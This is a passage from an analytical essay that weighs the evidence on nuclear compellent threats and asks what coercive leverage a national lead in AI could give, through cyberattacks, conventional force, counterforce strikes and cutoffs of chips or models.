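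Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear compellence could work in narrow circumstances. In an exchange with reviewers in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), they say a nuclear threat would be more believable from a state with weak conventional forces, from one whose survival was at stake, or in a world with little objection to nuclear use. They suggest that if Indian troops were marching on Islamabad, India would have to take seriously a Pakistani threat to strike New Delhi. The political scientist Dan Reiter, one of the reviewers, adds that compellence could also work when the demand is to undo a recent seizure of territory, since the challenger would be restoring the status quo and would face less backlash. Few states with a comfortable lead would be in Pakistan's position in that example.

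### The case that superiority pays

Other scholars object that counting threats misses most of what nuclear weapons do. A target considers everything its opponent could do, they argue, so the weapons influence a crisis even if nobody mentions them. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) looks for this influence in the International Crisis Behavior dataset. Its evidence includes 79 pairs of opposing states in 36 crises with at least one nuclear-armed participant. Nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones, and these crises were shorter than crises between states without nuclear weapons. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had the bomb.

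Matthew Kroenig goes further and claims that having more warheads than another nuclear power is also useful. In his view, a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one, so its opponent should back down first. He examined 52 pairs of states in 20 crises with nuclear weapons on both sides, and found that the state with the larger arsenal won more often. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, pointed out in 2014 that Kroenig and his critics could both be right. A nuclear threat against a non-nuclear state may be hard to believe, but a crisis between two nuclear powers is dangerous even if neither threatens anything.

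However, a state can win a crisis without compelling its opponent, either by deterring an attack or by winning the fighting. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85% of the observations in the dataset that both studies use contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo on American aircraft and rescued hundreds of hostages. The dataset records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, which had denounced the operation, although the United States had demanded nothing from it. Studies using the dataset have also counted the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although the ultimatum to Iraq failed. Downes and Glaser calculate that only 6% of Beardsley and Asal's cases and 17% of Kroenig's contain a nuclear compellent threat.

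If nuclear weapons give states influence even without explicit threats, nuclear-armed states should do better in ordinary bargaining. Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, whether or not they involved explicit threats. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, Perkovich's (2017) review of their book, reports that nuclear-armed states obtained concessions 35% of the time and other states 36%. These rates are poor support for the idea that nuclear weapons have such influence.

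Kyle Beardsley, one of the reviewers in Trager and colleagues' roundtable, thinks that figures like these don't rule out nuclear leverage. Ambitious states and states that have struggled to get their way may be more likely to build the bomb. If so, comparing nuclear states with others mixes the effect of the weapon with the traits that led them to build it. Stronger states may also demand more. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, gives the example of a powerful challenger that could expect to win 80% of a disputed territory in a war and a weak one that could expect 20%. If each demanded that share and half the targets refused, both would succeed half the time, but the powerful challenger would gain four times as much land.

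This is the best objection to Sechser and Fuhrmann, and it also applies to the territorial figures, because they are success rates too. It is less able to explain cases like the *Pueblo*, where a superpower asked for something small and still failed to get it. Nuclear weapons may help a state do well in crises, but nobody has yet shown that they help it extract concessions by threat.

### Threats that targets saw coming and threats that surprised them

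In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (*Security Studies*, June 2026), Downes and Glaser argue that both camps have neglected selection effects. A target that expects a nuclear threat considers the challenger's arsenal before deciding whether to resist. The less determined governments have therefore dropped out by the time the threat is made, so the size of the arsenal no longer predicts who will back down, and the outcome depends on what each side then does to show its resolve. If the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, less determined targets have had no chance to drop out, and a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger.

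A hypothetical example shows how much surprise can change the success rate of nuclear threats. Suppose a hundred governments each have something that a nuclear-armed state wants. If they know about its weapons and think it might use them, 80 give way without an explicit threat. The state then threatens the other 20, and six back down, a success rate of 30%. If nobody knows about the weapons, all 100 refuse at first, and 86 back down when the state reveals them and makes its threat. The success rate is now 86%, although the state gets 86 concessions in both cases.

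In the 2024 draft, Downes and Glaser count only cases in which a nuclear-armed state demanded a change and threatened, by words or visible preparations, to use a nuclear weapon. They find ten such threats in nine cases since 1945. Three of the threats succeeded, a success rate of 30%. The abstract of the published article makes the same argument but gives no counts.

| Target and year | Demand | Was the threat a surprise? | Result |
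|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Surrender | Yes | Success |
| Britain and France, 1956 | Leave the Suez Canal region | Yes | Failure |
| Western powers, 1958 | Leave West Berlin | No | Failure |
| Western powers, 1961 | Leave West Berlin | No | Failure |
| Soviet Union, 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Success, with concessions by both sides |
| China, 1969, first threat | Return to border talks | No | Failure |
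| China, 1969, second threat | Return to border talks | No | Success |
| Soviet Union and North Vietnam, 1969 | End the Vietnam War | No | Failure |
| Egypt, 1973 | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Yes | Failure |
| Pakistan, 2001–02 | Stop supporting terrorist groups | No | Failure |

If Cuba counts as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats succeeded and one of the other six did. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large one time in three. The case for distinguishing surprise threats from others therefore depends on its logic and on what happened in particular crises.

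Japan in 1945 is the clearest case of surprise. On 26 July the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without saying how. Japanese leaders did not know that an atomic bomb existed. On 6 August an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The explosion alone killed 70,000 people or more, and President Truman threatened further attacks of the same kind unless Japan accepted the Allied terms. On 9 August a second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Japan accepted the terms on 15 August.

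Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion did more to bring about Japan's surrender. After Hiroshima, most of the Japanese cabinet expected more atomic attacks, yet the cabinet remained split until Emperor Hirohito intervened. Downes and Glaser judge that the bombs played at least a significant part, which seems fair. But Japan was already losing a long war and could not retaliate, and the United States had to use the weapon before it could threaten anyone with it. Sechser leaves the case out of his data because the two states were already fighting.

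China in 1969 is Downes and Glaser's main example of a target that could have backed out. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty soldiers. After a larger clash on 15 March, Moscow demanded that China return to talks about the border. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. Mao Zedong ignored this pressure, apparently because he did not think the Soviet Union cared enough about the border to start a nuclear war.

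In August, Soviet diplomats began asking the American and other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about the inquiries on 27 August. The same day, the Chinese Communist Party ordered preparations to evacuate the big cities, and workers began digging air-raid shelters. Mao warned that one bomb could kill the whole leadership if it stayed together in Beijing. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, but China still wanted Moscow to admit that the border rested on unequal treaties. Beijing dropped that condition on 7 October, and talks opened on 20 October.

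Soviet nuclear superiority stayed the same between March and August, but Mao came to believe that Moscow might act on it. There are other possible explanations. For example, a message through Romania that President Nixon wanted better relations may have made talks with Moscow more attractive. Downes and Glaser reply that the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians do not mention that message, and that the evidence that Chinese leaders feared an attack is overwhelming.

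The Soviet Union won very little from the talks, though. China gave no ground, and Moscow made most of the concessions. Sechser and Fuhrmann call the episode a feeble success. Downes and Glaser answer that the Soviet Union demanded only talks and got them. Both descriptions are accurate, and they suggest that a nuclear threat may be believable enough to bring a rival to talks but not much use once they start.

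The case also shows that foreseen and surprise threats can be hard to tell apart. Downes and Glaser think Mao probably gave no thought to Soviet nuclear weapons when he ordered the ambush, which suggests surprise. But they class the second threat as foreseen because by August he had received months of warnings and had chosen to stay in the crisis. Cuba in 1962 is even harder to classify. Khrushchev knew about the American arsenal but did not expect a nuclear crisis because he was counting on secrecy. He withdrew the missiles because he feared that an American invasion of Cuba would end in nuclear war. Kennedy, who feared the same, promised not to invade and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

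### What the American monopoly won

After Hiroshima, the United States could no longer surprise other states with the atomic bomb, but for the next four years no other state had one. If a technological lead gives a state coercive power, those years should be full of American demands and foreign concessions.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of compellent threats by nuclear-armed states contain no American threat from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Truman suggested in his memoirs that a threat to use the bomb had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but as Perkovich notes, he never made one. The monopoly may have helped deter an attack on the Western garrison in Berlin, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin for nearly a year starting in June 1948, or from building its own bomb.

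This record cannot show what a more aggressive government would have obtained, because the United States hardly tried. Other states might also have given way without waiting for a demand, like the 80 quiet governments in the invented example. Downes and Glaser doubt that nuclear weapons have produced such concessions. A target can wait, since the threat may never come and the target can usually still yield if it does. Concessions large enough to matter would also be easy to see, and Downes and Glaser know of none. The best candidate other scholars have offered is the American decision to recognise Communist China after China had built a bomb, but Washington had other reasons for that decision, including its wish to isolate the Soviet Union.

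### What carries over to an AI lead

A lead in AI that everyone has watched grow would resemble the American nuclear monopoly after Hiroshima. Rivals would consider the leader's abilities when choosing their disputes, so many of the leader's threats would probably fail.

A capability that nobody foresaw would be closer to the Japanese case. Suppose two states are already confronting each other over an island, and one reveals that its AI systems have found a way to switch off the other's air defences. The target entered the dispute assuming it could defend itself, and now has to reconsider. Such a surprise is most likely with the "spiky" kind of AI that Pruet and colleagues describe. A visible lead could also surprise a rival that thought the lead irrelevant to the dispute, as Khrushchev's plan for Cuba shows. But surprise does not make up for weak motives or weak capabilities, as the Soviet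 Union found at Suez. The effect also wears off, because later targets will know about the capability.

The nuclear analogy understates what an AI lead could do. A nuclear weapon cannot hurt a country slightly, whereas an AI-assisted cyberattack could close a port for an afternoon, and the attacker could then repeat it or stop. Drones could also help to seize disputed territory. An AI lead might therefore meet both of the conditions that Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons fail to meet, so people who expect an AI lead to bring concessions can cite the leading sceptical theory of nuclear threats in their favour. However, conventional forces can meet those conditions too, and challengers with larger military budgets still got full compliance in only 36.2% of Sechser's episodes. Because an AI lead is easier to use than a nuclear weapon, it might match that record, but it might not exceed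 it.

The nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons first, is another difference. Nina Tannenwald, who has written a history of the taboo, argues in Trager and colleagues' roundtable that the expected backlash matters more in Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation than the low stakes or the availability of other forces. No such norm covers most military uses of AI, just as none covered the atomic bomb in 1945. Scholars disagree about why states have not used nuclear weapons since. The article *Nuclear Shibboleths* contrasts explanations that stress moral constraint with those that stress fear of nuclear retaliation. If fear is the main reason, it would also restrain a state with an AI lead against any nuclear-armed rival, unless AI helped that state find and destroy the rival's weapons.

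Nuclear weapons are also easier to recognise. Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do, and a government that wants to prove it has one can test it. Rivals have much less evidence of what software running in a data centre can do. They may fail to notice a dangerous capability, which makes surprise more likely, or refuse to believe in it when the leading state describes it. Japan fought on after the Potsdam Declaration, in which the Allies threatened destruction without mentioning the bomb.

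## What harm an AI lead would let a state threaten

Nuclear weapons work badly for compellence partly because no state can use them to hurt another slightly. A challenger therefore needs to know both how large a harm is (C in the inequality) and whether it can aim the harm at something the target values, match it to the size of the demand, hold it in reserve while the target decides, and stop it once the target complies. A harm that the challenger cannot stop raises q along with C, so it may add nothing to the threat.

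An AI lead could improve a state's ability to threaten cyberattacks and conventional attacks. Some people think it could also enable a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. These harms would require leads of very different sizes.

### The American lead in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI models by some months, and sources disagree about whether the gap is still shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, but the article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in reporting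 a small gap. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. It cites American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) among the reasons. A day later, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) pointed out that the United States has three leading AI companies while China has dozens of strong ones, so getting ahead of any one of them matters little.

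It is hard to convert a percentage gap in test scores into time. When the best models are close to the maximum score on a test, a three-point difference may hide many months of work. Public rankings also tend to leave out models that companies keep restricted, which would interest a government planning a threat. Allowing for these problems, a reasonable estimate of the American lead is between a few months and nine months. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the article on nuclear deterrence, Pimpale estimates the lead at seven months and warns that it could easily reverse. The longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more China's industrial capacity should help it build chips and power data centres.

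None of these figures measures a lead in fielded systems. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it could trail in AI models and still lead in some of the equipment that would matter in a fight over an island.

### Cyberattacks

A lead in AI models can do harm most directly through cyberattacks, because software weapons need no factory. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing its skill at hacking, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

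Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen tests, most of them of this skill, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, three to thirteen months). The model completed the entire attack on one of the British government's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

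Mythos's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the rise may come from people searching harder. The startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

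If the trend holds, a typical leading model would match Mythos Preview in November 2026, about seven months after its release. Access to models of this class stayed restricted for only two months. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is in that class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. If Chinese developers trail the trend in hacking by the same seven months as in models generally, they would catch up around June 2027, fourteen months after the announcement. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for that lag give a range of ten to twenty months.

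A challenger would probably get less than that from its lead, because the target's defences improve in the meantime. When American companies use a restricted model to fix widely used software, they also protect rivals that run the same software. The leader therefore can't keep a flaw secret for use against others without leaving its own companies exposed.

The challenger can easily vary the size of a cyberattack, and with care it can aim one well, though mistakes can do serious damage. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which Western governments attribute to Russia, was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. Holding a cyberattack in reserve is harder. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about attacks on nuclear command networks, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make two points that apply more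 widely. An attacker usually needs lasting access to the target's systems, which the target may discover, and rehearsing on the real network carries the same risk. A challenger that threatens a particular power grid also tells the defenders where to look.

The target also has no good way to check that the intruder has left its networks after the challenger calls off its attacks, so q stays high even if the target complies. Cyberattacks are therefore best suited to small demands with short deadlines. Winter-Levy calls the record of states trying to coerce nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations extremely mixed, "to put it very generously".

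### Cheaper and more precise conventional force

AI could make conventional weapons cheaper by doing the work of engineers, lawyers and administrators. Pimpale examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on overheads such as finance and legal work. Components could become cheaper for the same reason. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, while its parts may cost only a few thousand.

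On this basis, Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The companies' accounts support a smaller reduction. Making and launching their products takes 31% to 51% of their spending, so even if research, development and overheads cost nothing, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of what they are now. A tenfold cut would also require large savings in manufacturing. These are possible, since some manufacturing spending goes to engineers and expensive components, but they are harder to predict.

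Turning cheaper designs into fielded weapons would also take time. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss in *Against racing to AGI*, studied earlier general-purpose technologies. They think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, because strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Pruet and colleagues agree that general technologies and economic growth have often mattered more than particular weapons, but they show that the eventual effect can be large. For example, the marine chronometer, which merchant ships used to find their longitude, brought distant countries within reach of European navies.

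The Israeli and American campaign against Iran in June 2025 shows what precise conventional force can and cannot obtain. That spring, President Trump gave Iran about sixty days to reach a nuclear agreement, and the United States later insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium. Israel attacked on 13 June. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped planners sift data to choose targets. On 17 June, Trump called for "unconditional surrender", and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Iran's main nuclear sites. A ceasefire followed two days later.

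The attackers killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists and badly damaged the enrichment plants. This was brute force, since it did not depend on any Iranian decision. Iran agreed to stop fighting once Israel did, but not to end enrichment. In early July, it suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who then could not establish what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Bombing could not make Iran account for the material. AI was only one contributor to the military result, and Israel's agents inside Iran and its control of the air probably mattered more, so the campaign is weak evidence of what an AI lead would add.

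Of the three harms, conventional force is the easiest to use in bargaining. The challenger can aim it at one base or at a whole air force, and can add to it as the target holds out. Drones in a warehouse remain a threat for years, whereas the challenger may suddenly lose access to a network. The target can also see when the bombing stops. Even so, the better-armed challengers in Sechser's dataset of threats, whose forces had these advantages, failed about two times in three.

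### A counterforce strike

Nuclear powers deter each other because each has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If one side lost that capability, the other could threaten it with almost any harm.

Pimpale makes the strongest case that AI could make a disarming strike possible, because the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or new physics. States already know how to track submarines with satellites and underwater drones, find road-mobile missile launchers with satellites, and shoot down missiles with interceptors, but they haven't built these systems at the necessary scale because they cost too much. Better accuracy could also let an attacker use much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a strike politically thinkable.

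Pimpale's argument depends on how much each side must spend to cancel out the other's latest purchase. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defence then loses any spending contest. It would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, but that would be a hundredfold fall. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make interceptors and missiles equally expensive. A leader with a much larger economy might still win at equal prices.

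In the longer version, Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to be able to strike, and that only the United States and China could try. The attacker would do best in peacetime, when most of a rival's weapons are in known places and only a few submarines are at sea. Pimpale also expects AI systems to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. This forecast may prove too slow, because by late 2026 the strongest models were already finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

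The attacker would still have to destroy almost everything. Suppose a rival has 300 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 300th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
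| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even with a 99% success rate against each launcher, which would be extraordinary for any weapon, the attacker would almost certainly face retaliation. If each launcher carries one missile and missile defence stops nine in ten, then 99% works as well as 99.9% without a defence, and the chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5% to 74%. This is why Pimpale says that missile defence makes the plan viable. The United States now has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale puts their accuracy at 55%. Even if it had enough to fire one at every surviving missile, its chance of escaping retaliation would be only about 26%. Missing a submarine would also be much worse than missing a launcher, since Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

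The assumption that each launcher's fate is independent is doubtful, because the attacker would find the launchers with the same satellites and recognise them with the same software. If decoys fooled that software, the attacker would miss many launchers at once. Suppose that nine times in ten no launcher survives, while one time in ten a shared fault lets 30 escape. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and an average of three still survive. But compared with independent outcomes, the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 5% to 90%, and the chance of facing 30 surviving launchers rises from practically zero to 10%.

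An attacker could not know beforehand which of these calculations described its plan. James Fearon, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, points out that the strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could test it in the real world. He does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the odds. Cheaper hardware would not remove this problem.

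Winter-Levy and Lalwani, speaking to 80,000 Hours, add that submarines are hard to find and that defenders have cheap ways to make a strike harder. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A defender can play recordings of submarines underwater to confuse listeners, hang netting over roads, or build dummy launchers. Because an attacker needs near certainty, a defender only has to create doubt. Even if an attacker destroyed the command networks, British submarine crews might still carry out the written orders kept aboard each vessel in case the country is destroyed.

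Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that missile defence can be made good enough. They mention an American plan that might cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Fearon notes that a state facing a perfect shield could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country. Russia's development of a long-range nuclear torpedo appears to be partly a response to American missile defences.

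Nuclear strategists also disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal an attacker has to destroy. One school holds that even a surviving tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do unbearable damage, so destroying the rest gains nothing. The other, which has long shaped American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If the second school is right, a partly effective counterforce capability might make the leading state's threats to escalate more believable. The threatened state would then have to judge how much damage the leading state's government would accept, which depends more on politics than on technology.

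Pimpale and these critics disagree partly about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that fast AI progress could open a dangerous window if rivals took too long to adapt. There is some precedent for this, because American forces were for a time good at tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War, though never good enough for a disarming strike. How long a window lasts would depend on how soon the rival noticed it. Better software for analysing satellite pictures could stay secret, but rivals would notice a large missile shield being built. Missile defence is the most important part of Pimpale's plan, so the rival would probably see that part coming and have time to respond.

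A visible shield matters even more to a state that wants to coerce than to one that wants to attack. A state making threats has to reveal at least some of what it can do, whereas a surprise attack benefits from secrecy. Pimpale thinks a rival who understood its position might give in without a fight. The rival would also start working on countermeasures, though Pimpale expects the AI leader to improve its systems faster than the rival could respond.

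A counterforce strike does worst on the four tests. Carrying out only a small part of one would not be useful, because the target could still retaliate, and the challenger could not undo a strike if the target then complied. The main value of a counterforce strike for coercion would be indirect, because a target that believed it could not retaliate would have more to fear from the challenger's drones, bombers and cyberattacks.

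### Whether any lead could be decisive

People who expect an AI lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage usually have more than a disarming strike in mind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, including weapons that nobody can yet foresee. They call the result a "strategic monopoly", with rivals at the leader's mercy. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a leader that automated military research might jump years, decades or even centuries ahead in technology, and that nuclear weapons would then only buy other states some time.

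This is possible only if a small lead can grow, as Aschenbrenner expects once AI does most AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how the leader in AI could use its growing lead to interfere with rivals' AI development and to build up an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

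In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a slight lead over rivals would not be decisive, and they doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead. Each step up in capability may take more resources than the last, while followers can learn from the leader's models or steal them. They say that AI companies are at the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would reliably stop a determined state from stealing models. They also argue that if AI systems rapidly built better and better AI systems, humans would be more likely to lose control of them, in which case no government would hold the advantage.

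Followers need to know they are behind, and they need a working copy of the stolen model and the computing power to run it. Better security could therefore make a lead last longer than the authors expect. Pimpale thinks today's leading companies are close together partly because researchers who change jobs carry secrets with them, and that governments might stop this.

However, thinking is only part of military research. Pimpale accepts that beyond some point, smarter AI would stop speeding up a weapons programme because people could not run the experiments fast enough. Pruet and colleagues give the example that if AI made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030, a century's worth of advances would arrive by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. Even with those advances, a state would still have to build the sensors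 and deploy them at sea.

Fearon objects that if we may assume that AI has any power physics allows, no defence works and there is nothing left to discuss. He suggests asking what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. For example, it could not foresee a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private, or change overnight how thousands of people in a large organisation work. Limits like these do not rule out a decisive advantage, but they make it unlikely that a lead in models alone would produce one quickly. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, similarly think that AI might be able to disable a nuclear arsenal but that this is far from obvious.

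### The lead each threat would need

The table gives a rough judgement of the lead that each harm would require, based on the estimates above.

| Harm | What the state must lead in | Size of lead | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Models, plus access to the target's networks | Several months | Until the deadline passes, with new access as the target repairs its systems |
| Conventional force | Weapons, sensors and trained units in service | About one generation of equipment | Years |
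| Counterforce strike | Satellites, interceptors and accurate missiles in large numbers | Enough to outpace every countermeasure | Two to five years to build, then as long as the leader makes demands |

The present American lead is large enough for the first row, but not by itself for the other two. Suppose the United States started building a counterforce capability seven months before China began to respond, and both worked at the same speed. China would finish its countermeasures at most seven months after the American systems were ready, and probably sooner, since decoys and netting take less time to produce than satellites. China would remain vulnerable for years only if the American lead grew during construction, as advocates of the decisive-lead view expect. That expectation is also why they worry that rivals might attack before the work is finished.

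Winter-Levy's "balance of nerves" limits what the leader can demand from a target with a secure nuclear arsenal. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in Fearon's comparison, because each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, but the United States has little leverage on the issues that matter most to the Russian government.

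The target's arsenal lowers p in the inequality, because the target knows that the challenger also fears nuclear war and so doubts that the challenger will carry out its threat over something vital. Suppose C is 150 and q is 0.1. If p is 0.6, the target will accept losses of up to 75. If its arsenal cuts p to 0.2, it will accept losses of only up to 15. The leader might still win a concession on fishing rights or the release of a prisoner. It would probably not get a nuclear-armed rival to give up territory, or to abandon an AI programme that the rival considered essential to its survival.

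States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally lack the protection of nuclear deterrence. A state with an AI lead and better drones and missiles could threaten them with much of what Israel and the United States did to Iran, at a lower cost to itself. An AI lead would increase the harm it could threaten against these states more than against others.

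## Threats to withhold chips, models and computing power

A nuclear arsenal protects a state much better against bombing than against a refusal to sell. Nobody expects a government to start a nuclear war over undelivered chips, so a state that leads in AI can threaten to cut off a nuclear-armed rival's supplies with much less of the nuclear risk that weakens its military threats. It can also make this threat against allies, which it would never bomb. It can withhold the specialised chips that train and run AI models, cloud computing (the use of such chips in someone else's data centre), and the best models.

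### What a cutoff costs the target

The United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation for a chip embargo. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most capable AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists the number of these machines and of leading chip factories among the physical limits on the AI race. Cloud computing is harder to control, because anyone who owns the chips can rent them out. American control is tightest over models, which American companies run on their own servers and can switch off within hours.

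Chips a country already owns keep working, so an embargo hurts it gradually, as other countries buy better ones. Computing power matters even to a country with good models of its own. Pruet and colleagues explain that with enough computing power to reason at length, a model can solve many problems it otherwise could not. They leave open whether computing power will become a decisive resource for nations.

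The target's loss, C in the inequality, is the difference in value between the thing withheld and the best available substitute. A country cut off from American models can use Chinese ones, which trail by some months, or models it has already downloaded, which nobody can take back. A narrow AI lead therefore limits how much the leader can hurt others by withdrawing access. The exception is work that requires the best model, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does.

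Substitution also shrinks the loss over time. Suppose a target loses 10 in the first month of a cutoff and replaces a tenth of the original shortfall each month. Its losses of 10, 9, 8 and so on add up to 55. If it replaces only a twentieth each month, they add up to 105. With the modest lead in the island example, p − q was 0.5 and v + f + h was 30. The slower target would comply, because 0.5 × 105 = 52.5 is more than 30, and the faster one would refuse, because 0.5 × 55 = 27.5 is less, although both lose the same amount in the first month.

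If the target can withhold something in return, carrying out the threat would also hurt the state that made it, which lowers p. China can retaliate this way. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and about 80% of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

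### How often economic sanctions work

Political scientists have studied threats to withhold trade for decades. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the TIES dataset, which covers 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. The United States was the main sender in just over 48% of them, and also the most frequent target.

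The success rate in TIES depends on whether one counts negotiated settlements, in which the sender also gives something up, as successes. It also depends on whether one counts 388 cases as failures or leaves them out, because the dispute was still going on or the researchers could not determine its outcome.

| Definition of success | All 1,412 cases | The 1,024 with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
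| Target gives in, partly or fully | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| Target gives in, or the two sides settle | 40.8% | 56% |
| Sender achieves more of its goals than the target | 32.2% | 44% |

The first definition fits the question of leverage best, because a sender might have obtained many of the settlements by ordinary trading. Even that definition is looser than Sechser's, which requires full compliance. He found that 41.4% of military threats met his standard, so sanctions do not look more effective. Results are similar in the Global Sanctions Database, which includes only imposed sanctions. Senders in it completely achieved 35% of their objectives (New York Times, 2022), though two of the database's researchers cautioned that such judgements are partly subjective.

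Some scholars argue that sanctions work best as threats. A target that is going to yield has good reason to do so before its losses begin, so the sanctions that states do impose fall mostly on targets determined to resist. The TIES data partly support this. If settlements count as successes, 262 of the 576 successes (45%) came at the threat stage, and a study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed them. But including threats raises the success rate only from 37% to 41%, because TIES also contains about 300 threats that neither succeeded nor led to sanctions.

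On the strict definition, sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases when several states imposed them and in 31% when one state did. *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages*, a summary of work by Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, reports that both influences hold up when researchers change their statistical models. A chip embargo that the Netherlands and Taiwan joined would therefore have better odds than a purely American one. Part of the difference in success rates may arise because coalitions form more easily when a demand is modest or widely popular.

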